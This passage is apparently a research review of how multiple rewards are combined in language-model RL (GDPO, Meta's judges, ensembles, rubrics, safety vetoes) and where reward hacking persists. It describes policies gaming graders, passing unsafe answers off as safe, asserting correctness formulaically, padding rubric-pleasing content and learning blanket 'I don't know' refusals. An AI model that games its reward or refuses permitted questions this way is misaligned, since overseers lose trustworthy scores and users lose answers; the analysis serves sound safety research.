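Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation also changes its effective weight. Under GDPO, one point of reward $k$ counts for $w_k/\operatorname{std}(r_k)$, so a reward that rarely varies has a large effect when it does.

Suppose a developer gives correctness and length equal weight. In a group of 16 responses to a maths problem, 8 are correct, and one of the wrong ones is too long. Under GRPO, a point for either correctness or length changes the advantage by 1.6. Under GDPO, a correctness point changes it by 1.9 and a length point by 4.0, so length counts about twice as much as correctness in this group despite the equal weights.

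This may explain part of GDPO's success in the maths experiment. Late in training, nearly every response met the length limit, and in groups where all of them do, GDPO and GRPO give the same advantages apart from the batch step. They differ most in the few groups with an overlong response, where GDPO penalises the violation much more heavily. Liu and colleagues tried length weights between 0.25 and 1, but did not test GRPO with a stronger length reward.

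*Two is better than one* (2026) points out that a plain sum also implicitly weights the rewards, because the one with the larger spread dominates the total. In its experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normalising each reward separately kept accuracy at its peak through training, while accuracy with the plain sum peaked early and drifted down.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel a weight completely. If the responses differ only in a small bonus, multiplying that bonus by 0.1 or by 1 gives the same advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) varied the size of such a bonus tenfold, and training collapsed every time. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so they still affect the advantages, but the normalising also scales trivial differences up to the size of large ones.

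*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, is the most negative about GDPO. Its logs cover four variants, none of which beat a simpler gated baseline. The book concludes that the first variant diluted the correctness signal by normalising five rewards separately, and it recommends rewarding secondary goals only when the answer is correct. The logs are brief summaries of one project's runs, and one of the four ran out of memory, so they don't refute Liu and colleagues' results. But the advice fits their finding that the gate worked better than changing the weights.

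Other methods adjust the formula. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) changes each reward's weight according to how close that reward is to its maximum, and *SAW* (2026) changes the weights according to the stage of training. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards and can run on top of GDPO, though this combination is not claimed to help in every case.

### Safety as one channel among several

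If safety is one of five equally weighted rewards, high scores on the other four can outweigh a safety failure. Suppose one response out of 16 is unsafe. Under GDPO, its safety advantage is −3.75. If the response is one standard deviation above average on each of the other four rewards, its total advantage is 0.25, so training makes the unsafe response more likely.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, keep safety separate from the summed rewards. They train a model to talk to people with dementia, using a simulated patient. Three rewards come from a grader that reads the whole conversation, and two come from rules that track whether the patient's distress and resistance fall after each turn. A separate safety judge checks the conversation for serious violations, such as approving something dangerous. If it finds one, the advantage at every turn becomes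 $-\lambda$, regardless of the other rewards.

The veto also solves a problem in both GRPO and GDPO. If every response in a group is unsafe, they all have the same safety score, so the safety reward gives no signal and training reinforces whichever unsafe response is best in other ways. With the veto, all of them get $-\lambda$.

Each of the five rewards contributes between −1 and 1, so a clean conversation can score as low as −5. A violating conversation is therefore guaranteed to score below every clean one only if $\lambda$ is above 5, although Song and colleagues write that it always does.

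They also replace GDPO's normalisation with ranks, which run from −1 for the worst response to 1 for the best, with tied responses sharing the average of their ranks. For yes-or-no rewards, this undoes the change in weights. In the maths example above, a point for length and a point for correctness would each be worth 16/15, however rare the violation.

The trained model outperformed versions trained with PPO, GRPO and GDPO. It differed from them in its turn-by-turn rewards and ranks as well as the veto, so the comparison doesn't show how much the veto contributed. The veto also relies on a single judge, and a violation the judge misses keeps its full advantage.

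## What evidence is there that combined rewards are harder to hack?

Scorers that measure different things should seldom make the same mistakes, so a response that exploits one scorer's weakness may still fail with another. A reward model trained on preferences may overrate a confident tone or a long answer, but neither helps a response pass a maths check or a unit test. If a failed check also cancels the reward model's score, fluent writing can't make up for a wrong answer.

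*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) lists some responses that Meta's reward models overrated. One prompt asked the model to simplify $9\cdot\frac{12}{7}\cdot\left(-\frac{35}{36}\right)$. A response that lost the minus sign and gave 15 scored 4.75, while a response with the correct answer, −15, scored 4.59. Another prompt asked for a function that recognises perfect cubes. A response that just listed cubes, some of them wrong, scored 1.8, while a short calculation that the paper labels high quality scored 0.96. The calculation is also wrong, which the researchers apparently missed. It uses Python's integer square root where it needs a cube root, so it doesn't recognise 27. Unit tests on a handful of cubes would have caught this error.

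### How Meta's judges enter the reward

To catch such errors, Xu and colleagues added "judges", programs or language models that check whether a response violates a requirement. The team divided the prompts into five tasks and gave each task one reward model and its own judges.

| Task | Reward model | Main judges |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | False refusals, factual errors |
| Following instructions | Helpfulness | Program check of exact requirements, such as two paragraphs |
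| Maths and code | Helpfulness | Known answers, unit tests |
| Engagement | Predicted user approval | False refusals |
| Harmful requests | Safety | Llama Guard 2 |

A response that fails any one judge counts as a violation. The team tried three ways of using these marks. The method it calls CRPG starts from the reward

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

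where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt. Suppose the baseline response to the maths problem above scores 4.0. Without a judge, the wrong answer gets $\sigma(0.75)=0.68$ and the right answer gets $\sigma(0.59)=0.64$, so training favours the wrong one. With the judge, the wrong answer gets 0 and the right answer keeps its 0.64. Unlike Llama 2's gate, this rule ranks every response that passes above every response that fails. CRPG then multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks to zero as the policy moves away from the starting model.

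CRRAFT, another of the three methods, discards all violations and trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response that remains. CODPO pairs the highest-scoring response that passed with the lowest-scoring violation and trains the policy to prefer the passing response. This pairing leaves out the violations with high learned scores, which matter most for reward hacking. That may partly explain why CODPO did worst of the three on most tests.

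### The coding scores that collapsed

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had some training on comparisons. Xu and colleagues trained it for 600 steps with each of their three methods and with PPO, using the same prompts and batch size. They also tried DPO, which trains the policy directly on stored comparisons without a reward model. The table gives percentages, and higher is better except in the last two rows. The coding tests, MBPP and HumanEval, each have a version with no worked examples in the prompt and a version with four.

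| Test | Start | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
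| Unsafe responses | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that CRPG and CRRAFT beat PPO and DPO on every benchmark. CRRAFT scored lower than both PPO and DPO on MBPP with four examples, and CRPG gave more unsafe responses than any other method, although it also refused far fewer harmless requests. With the same judges, the balance between safety and refusal varied widely depending on the training method.

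PPO's coding scores collapsed, which the paper calls severe reward hacking. But unlike the other methods, PPO had no judges, used a single reward model trained on all the preference data together, and kept the same settings for every task. To isolate the judges' effect, the team removed every judge from CRPG and kept everything else the same, including the prompts, the separate reward models and the training method. After about 180 steps, the coding scores without examples in the prompt fell sharply, as they had under PPO. Maths scores still improved, but by less than with the judges. So the judges prevented the collapse, and separate reward models were not enough without them.

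PPO's policy could still program after the collapse. It solved only 0.2% of the MBPP problems without examples, but 62% with four, as many as CRPG's policy. The starting model already did far worse on HumanEval without examples (15% compared with 70%). The tests without examples therefore seem to depend heavily on something other than programming skill, perhaps on how the response presents the code. The coding judge extracts a block of code from the response and runs it, so it also fails correct code in the wrong format. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and think it may teach the policy to follow instructions. The judge may have done more to preserve the code's format than its correctness. Users would notice either kind of failure, though, and the reward model apparently missed the one that occurred.

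The ablation also changes how much information the reward contains, because the maths and coding judges are given the correct answers and unit tests, which the reward model never had. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to solve maths problems from answer and format checks alone, so the judges might have done nearly as well without a learned score. Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the judges alone, so it's unclear whether the combination was better than its best component.

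### Preferences and attributes in one model

Most chat prompts have no known answer to check a response against. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* instead uses ratings of several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A single preference score may reward long, vague answers, but such answers should do badly on some of the attributes, so the policy would need to do well in several ways at once. Averaging the attributes weakens this argument, because a high rating on one can offset a low rating on another, just as in a sum.

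The model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, $f$, and computes two kinds of score from it. One is an ordinary preference score with weights $w$, and the other is a set of attribute scores with weights $W$. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$-\log\sigma\big(w^\top(f_c-f_r)\big)+\lVert W^\top f-a\rVert^2$$

Here $f_c$ and $f_r$ represent the preferred and rejected responses in a comparison, and $a$ contains a response's attribute ratings. Both losses update the same representation, so training on the attribute ratings can also change the preference score.

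In the main test of reward hacking, the team used attribute ratings only for responses already in its preference data, so the joint model learned from extra labels but no extra text. The team then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a different dataset, which makes errors by the reward model more likely. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on that second dataset, scored the results. The team also ran best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 responses.

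The paper plots its results but doesn't list the numbers. A method that learns separate rewards for quality and length improved slightly in sampling but got worse in reinforcement learning, so correcting for length wasn't enough. Combining the scores of two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, worked better, but in sampling this pair did worse than the plain preference model because the attribute model was weak. The joint model did best in both sampling and reinforcement learning.

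But the joint model's preference score worked about as well on its own as when the team averaged it with the attribute scores. A policy trained on the preference score alone has only one score to optimize, so most of the gain came from a better preference score, and hardly any from training the policy on several scores at once.

The paper explains this with a theorem. If $r_s$ is the preference score and $r_m$ the average attribute score, then under certain assumptions

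$$r_m(x,y)\ge c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

so a high preference score guarantees a reasonable average across the attributes. The guarantee may be very weak, though. One of the assumptions is that the representation $f$ has a limited size, and this alone ensures that the inequality holds for any $c$ if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. It is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small. It also concerns predicted attribute scores rather than true ones, and a strange response that distorts the shared representation could raise both predictions.

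On RewardBench, the team compared joint models with plain preference models and with ensembles (groups of reward models for the same goal). All started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Training data | Plain | Ensemble of three | Joint, preference score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, plus 20,000 rated responses for the joint model | 64.2% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| 400,000 comparisons, plus 240,000 rated responses for the joint model | 68.2% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

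The joint model had more data here, so its lead could come from the additional responses as well as the new kind of label. Its lead over the ensemble also shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8 with the larger datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one by even less, 89.0% to 88.8%.

A stronger starting model also reduced reward hacking. With reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model instead of Gemma, the plain preference model showed no clear hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still reached higher gold scores.

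### Several reward models for the same goal

Ensembles make it easier to isolate the effect of combining scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. No model had better information, so any gain over the average member had to come from combining them. However, the ensemble needed about five times as much computing power as a single model.

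The team compared three ways of combining the scores. The mean can still be too high if one member greatly overrates a response. The minimum is too high only if every member overrates it. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises responses that the members disagree about.

With best-of-12,500 sampling, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for single reward models. The gain was about 75% when the team reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. The mean led to over-optimisation with these noisy labels, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not in either case. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the rest. Stopping over-optimisation with a single reward model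 trained on the noisy labels required a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can give more weight to the members with low scores but pays a price, set by $\beta$, for moving away from equal weights. For $K$ members with scores $R_i$, the worst the adversary can do is

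$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This equals the mean when $\beta$ is very large and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

The variance rule can fail badly when the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

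| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score well below the lowest one any ensemble member gave, which nothing in the ensemble justifies. In the middle row, it isn't cautious enough. The formula also treats disagreement as uncertainty about a single quantity, so it doesn't suit a mix of helpfulness and safety.

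### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. For example, if all ten members give a bad response a score of 2, the formula gives it 2 for every value of $\beta$.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size. Within each set of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test responses, with standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points or less.

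Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more about responses chosen for their high scores. When two of these models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement also grew as a policy trained against one of them. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more with each other, so they also tended to overrate the same responses.

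Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. Some combined models from five different pretraining runs, while others combined models that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining did best. The two kinds had the same data, model size and number of models, so the advantage of different pretraining came from more varied errors.

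Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more varied ensembles, because every member of the ensemble made the same mistake and there was no disagreement to penalise. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Combining different kinds of reward could reduce errors that an ensemble of one kind can't, such as the two errors about length. An accuracy reward favours summaries that are too short and a quality reward favours ones that are too long, so adding the two might cancel part of each error. Adding more accuracy models wouldn't do this, because they would all favour short summaries. The weights would still have to roughly balance the two errors, and the right weights could vary from one document to the next.

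In practice, ensembles are often less varied than the best ones Eisenstein and colleagues tested. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the simplest ensembles use different random seeds, sometimes with resampled data. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a version that needs less compute, in which all members share one network and differ only in their output layers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to error, probably because all members started from the same language model.

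Meta's two safety judges for harmful requests, the safety reward model and Llama Guard 2, could also share blind spots from pretraining, because both started from versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They were then trained on different data, which should make their errors less alike, but they still have a closer connection than a reward model and a unit test, which have no pretraining in common.

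### Unlike signals, more data or a better component?

Eisenstein and colleagues provide good evidence that varied errors help even when accuracy and data stay the same. Scorers of different kinds should make more varied errors than five copies of one model, so it is reasonable to expect them to help more. But the experiment measured only one goal at a time, so it is more direct evidence for the cross-checking that Amodei and colleagues proposed than for adding a safety reward to a helpfulness reward.

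Experiments that combine different kinds of reward usually change something else too. Meta's judges also used correct answers, and the attribute ratings improved the preference score itself. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation and Moskovitz and colleagues' constraints also reduced over-optimisation, but by changing how the policy used a given set of rewards. In Mu and colleagues' ablation, OpenAI's rules worked about equally well on safety-related prompts with or without the helpfulness score.

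As a control, *Arena-T2I Hard* also trained on each reward alone, and only the pair improved both scores. This is good evidence that each reward contributes something the other does not, but it is little help in judging whether the pair also protects qualities that neither reward measures.

A fairer test would give every version the same information. Raters could score one set of responses on several attributes, and researchers could use those ratings to train three policies. One would learn from a single reward model fitted to the overall ratings, another from an ensemble of such models, and the third from a separate model for each attribute. Each version would use the same total computing power, and people who had not supplied any of the ratings would judge the results. If the policy with separate attribute models did best, extra data or a better-informed component could not explain its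 advantage.

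## Where can a model still exploit the gaps between signals?

Scorers that make different mistakes are harder to fool at the same time, but sometimes a policy only has to fool one of them. The earlier example had three answers to a dangerous question: a full, unsafe answer (A), a flat refusal (B) and a safe partial answer (C). Suppose the policy learns to write a fourth answer, D, which is as dangerous as A but worded so that the safety model misjudges it. An accurate scorer would give D 5 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, but the safety model gives it 2 for safety. The last column of the table shows how many points the safety model must overrate D by before D outscores the other three answers.

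| Rule | Best of A, B and C | D | Error that lets D win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 4 (A) | 7 | 1.0 |
| Sum with safety × 1.8 | 2.8 (C) | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum with safety × 3 | 6 (B) | 11 | 2.3 |
| Gate at safety 0 | 1 (C) | 5 | 2.0 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −0.63 (C) | −0.13 | 2.2 |
| Minimum | 1 (C) | 2 | 3.0 |

Every rule picks D because the safety model overrates it by 4 points, and no rule can correct for that. The minimum requires the largest error before it picks D, but 3 points is enough. The weighted sum that made C win requires an error of only 0.8 points.

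On safety alone, the refusal beats D by 3 to 2, so training only for safety would not favour D. Adding the helpfulness score makes D the best response, because an unsafe answer that passes as safe earns both rewards. Similarly, in the log-sigmoid experiments, a harmlessness reward strengthened the incentive to exploit errors in the helpfulness model.

A sceptic could even argue that training on both scores makes the harm harder to detect. A policy trained on helpfulness alone would write A, and running the safety model on it would reveal the problem, whereas a policy trained on both writes D, which is just as harmful but looks safe in the logs.

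### Why no combined reward is exempt

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this kind of failure is possible for almost any imperfect reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

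$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ is true quality, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress but makes the policy worse.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy reachable from it by small changes in its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy in the set the same value or both rank the policies in the same order. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set. So does the set of policies whose proxy score is within some fixed distance of the best, so the result still holds when policies with low proxy scores are excluded.

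The theorem is so strict because a policy's value is an average over the responses it might write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true values of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the responses correctly. But a policy that writes the worst response half the time and the best response the other half has a true value and a proxy score of 1.5. Switching to a policy that always writes the middle response raises the proxy score to 2 and lowers the true value to 1. For a single prompt, a proxy avoids this problem only if it equals the true value times a positive constant, plus another constant.

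A weighted sum, minimum, product or gate combines the component rewards into one number for each response. Each composite is therefore a single reward function, so the theorem applies to it.

Extra components can still help when the policy has fewer options. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally important rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although the kitchen still earns nothing. But if the robot can also choose at random, the second reward becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth twice as much.

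### Does a constraint escape the theorem?

A limit on an average works differently because it applies to the whole policy rather than to single responses. The rule "meet the safety limit, then maximise helpfulness" doesn't rank policies by one reward function, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward.

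But the exemption is narrow. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, the set of policies that meet the limit contains an open set. The theorem applies within that open set, so the helpfulness score and true quality are hackable there unless they rank its policies in the same order. And once the Lagrange multiplier settles, training maximises an ordinary weighted sum.

Suppose the average safety score must be at least 1. The policy with the highest helpfulness score then gives response D three-quarters of the time and response A the rest, averaging 5.25 on helpfulness and exactly 1 on safety, even though both responses are unsafe. This is a worse form of safety compensation, because D's undeserved high safety score offsets A's accurate low one. Penalising each violation separately, as RePO does, would discourage A but not D.

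The theorem may not apply to neural networks. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. For infinite sets without an open subset, they give one example where such a partner exists and one where it doesn't. They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition even covers a robot that washes dishes when it could have solved climate change, an alternative nobody expects training to discover. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for combined rewards, but only experiments can show how often training finds the failures.

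### Cheap answers that satisfy one component

Some very simple responses score well on one component. In Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, an evasive refusal was enough to satisfy the harmlessness goal. The OpenAI model that refused every safe request is a more extreme case.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, observed a similar collapse with a fixed reward for abstaining. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. On one dataset, the grader matched text against short reference answers and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful audit counted as right. One of the models ended up saying "I don't know" to every question in four of six runs.

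The reward explains why abstaining became so attractive. With a perfect key, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the key rejects 38% of right answers, that threshold rises to $0.5/0.62=81\%$. The four collapsed models had also lost some ability. When forced to answer, they got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% before training.

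### Errors that fall on one kind of prompt

When the false rejections were concentrated on one topic, the policy learned to avoid it. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B with another language model as the grader, which was so strict that it accepted only 35% of Llama's answers before training. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the grader rejected 11 of those answers. Llama then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training, when tested on new questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

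To check the cause, they copied a grader's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. At a more lenient setting, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the copied grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve. At the strict setting, the policy also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own grader would have accepted.

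Misrouted prompts could cause the same problem. Mu and colleagues' classifier mislabelled some requests, and DeepSeek never scored its helpfulness set for safety, but neither team reported how its policy behaved on the affected prompts. A policy can't change a prompt's route, because the developer assigns it before the policy writes anything. The policy may learn little from scattered routing errors, but if the errors cluster on one topic, the capitals experiment suggests that a few wrong rewards could change its behaviour on the whole topic.

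That experiment covered only short factual answers. Yue and Vance also tried a refusal task, but the graders' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is still unclear whether the effect carries over to safety.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Adding more graders did not solve the problem with the capitals. Yue and Vance replaced the single grader with a majority vote of five models that was equally strict overall, but the vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers. Models trained on the vote lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals. In a comparison of four graders from different developers, when one grader rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

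The same thing can happen when graders accept too much. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems without giving it any correct answers. Its reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With longer training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that repeatedly asserted the answer was right.

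They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators, one of them the policy itself. This average is the logical AND from the log-sigmoid rule divided by four, so a confident "No" from one evaluator would have lowered the reward sharply. Averaging made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Including the true answer in the evaluator's prompt worked much better than adding three more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when true answers were included for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. This is good evidence for combining signals from different kinds of sources, because the true answers gave the evaluators information they lacked. However, true answers protect only correctness, and few chat prompts have a known answer.

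Helpfulness and safety scorers can share errors too. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of them. They also had a version of GPT-4 label which responses were helpful and harmless. GPT-4 agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on these comparisons, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times.

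On these pairs, one model often would not catch the other's mistakes, even though the two were trained independently. But some of the human labels are probably wrong, as Revel and colleagues acknowledge, and in those cases both models may have been right.

### When one score drowns out another

A policy can also let one score fall to raise another, even when every score is accurate, because the reward with the larger spread dominates a plain sum. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and failing a safety check subtracts one point, a response can offset the failure by scoring one point higher on helpfulness, which is a third of a standard deviation.

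*MO-GRPO* (2025) warns that GRPO is prone to reward hacking when it trains on several rewards. *Two is better than one* measured how much one reward can dominate another, using two rewards that need no outside grader, one for agreement among the policy's own answers and one for its confidence. Simply adding the two gave the confidence reward about ten times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward, which had almost no effect.

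GDPO corrects for mismatched reward scales separately in each group of responses. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines yes-or-no rubric checks with continuous reward-model scores, instead normalizes each reward using a mean and standard deviation set before training. If 10% of responses fail a check at the start, its standard deviation is 0.3, so failing it lowers the normalized reward by about 3.3 points. This penalty stays the same across groups for the whole run, but the fixed values may stop matching the policy's scores as training goes on. Both methods can correct a mismatch in scale, but a reward that misjudges certain responses will still misjudge them.

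### What a long rubric leaves out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics, which can contain dozens of criteria, still leave gaps that a model can exploit. It used medical and science questions, and each question had its own rubric. A verifier model judged every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. The study compared a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies also judged the same criteria but were not used in training.

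At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and counted how many of these credits all three outside judges rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Wrong new credits |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

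The two verifiers made much the same kinds of errors. Both often accepted a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or gave credit for a claim the response never stated. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that one verifier may not cover the other's weaknesses, although they may have been wrong about different responses.

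A better verifier did not make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, three outside judge models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

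Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding things more than they penalise mistakes. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. During training, the share of these criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria about errors or unwanted content had under 9% of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A standard disclaimer can satisfy some of the safety criteria, so a policy can earn safety credit without giving a safer answer.

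The evidence is correlational, and each configuration was trained only once. The judges were also models, and without a rubric they may just penalize long answers. But their ratings for factual correctness fell along with those for conciseness, and a reward for medical answers should not allow that.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on one template to satisfy the rubric. If all criteria have equal weight, though, a response's expected score on a random half is the same as its score on the full list, so the method doesn't change which response scores best on average. Any protection has to come from how the varying scores affect learning. The method also can't supply a criterion missing from the original rubric.

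### Do separate scores make failures easier to repair?

Separate scores help developers find trade-offs between goals that a single overall score would hide. Response A's −2 for safety, for example, shows them which component to examine. Separate scores don't help with response D, which scores well on both components, because successfully exploiting a component raises its score.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to a rubric grader. The reward was the grader's ordinary score plus 0.5 if the response had a particular feature, such as praising itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. The total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell, so the team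 could date the start of hacking, which ranged from step 68 to step 478.

The team could see the divergence because it had added the bias itself and still had the score without it. Real graders' biases aren't scored separately, so a developer with two real graders would see a similar divergence only if the second didn't share the first one's bias. Biases that often appeared alongside good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner. These are probably the hardest to notice, since the ordinary score may be rising at the same time.

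In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak verifier's scores were still at or near their highest at the end of training, long after the outside judges' scores had stopped improving, so a developer watching them would have had no warning. The policy's own probabilities were a better signal. The team showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' score, and it needed no other grader. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criterion had failed.

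Breaking scores down further does help locate errors once someone has a more reliable judgement to compare them with. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of the wrongly awarded credits came from criteria with several requirements, where the verifier overlooked one. A developer could split such criteria, although the paper doesn't test this. Yue and Vance found it useful to break results down by kind of question. Accuracy and the overall abstention rate looked normal while the policy gave up on most questions in one category, but the rejections by category had already revealed the problem before training. Correcting twelve verdicts then prevented most of the damage.

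Repairs are less reliable when the policy has other errors to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a language model as the only grader. They first taught it to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer that such graders sometimes accept. For each kind, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the kind with the highest product was the first to take over. The kind that the grader accepted most often was the first to take over in only six of those runs.

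They then repeated four runs with one kind of worthless answer blocked. In two of these, they blocked the kind the grader accepted most readily, and the policy exploited the same weakness as before. In the other two, they blocked the kind that had come to dominate the policy's answers. This delayed hacking by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy switched to another kind. The researchers had planted these weaknesses deliberately, so a policy might have fewer alternatives in ordinary training. Still, fixing the most obvious error in a component may delay hacking only briefly.

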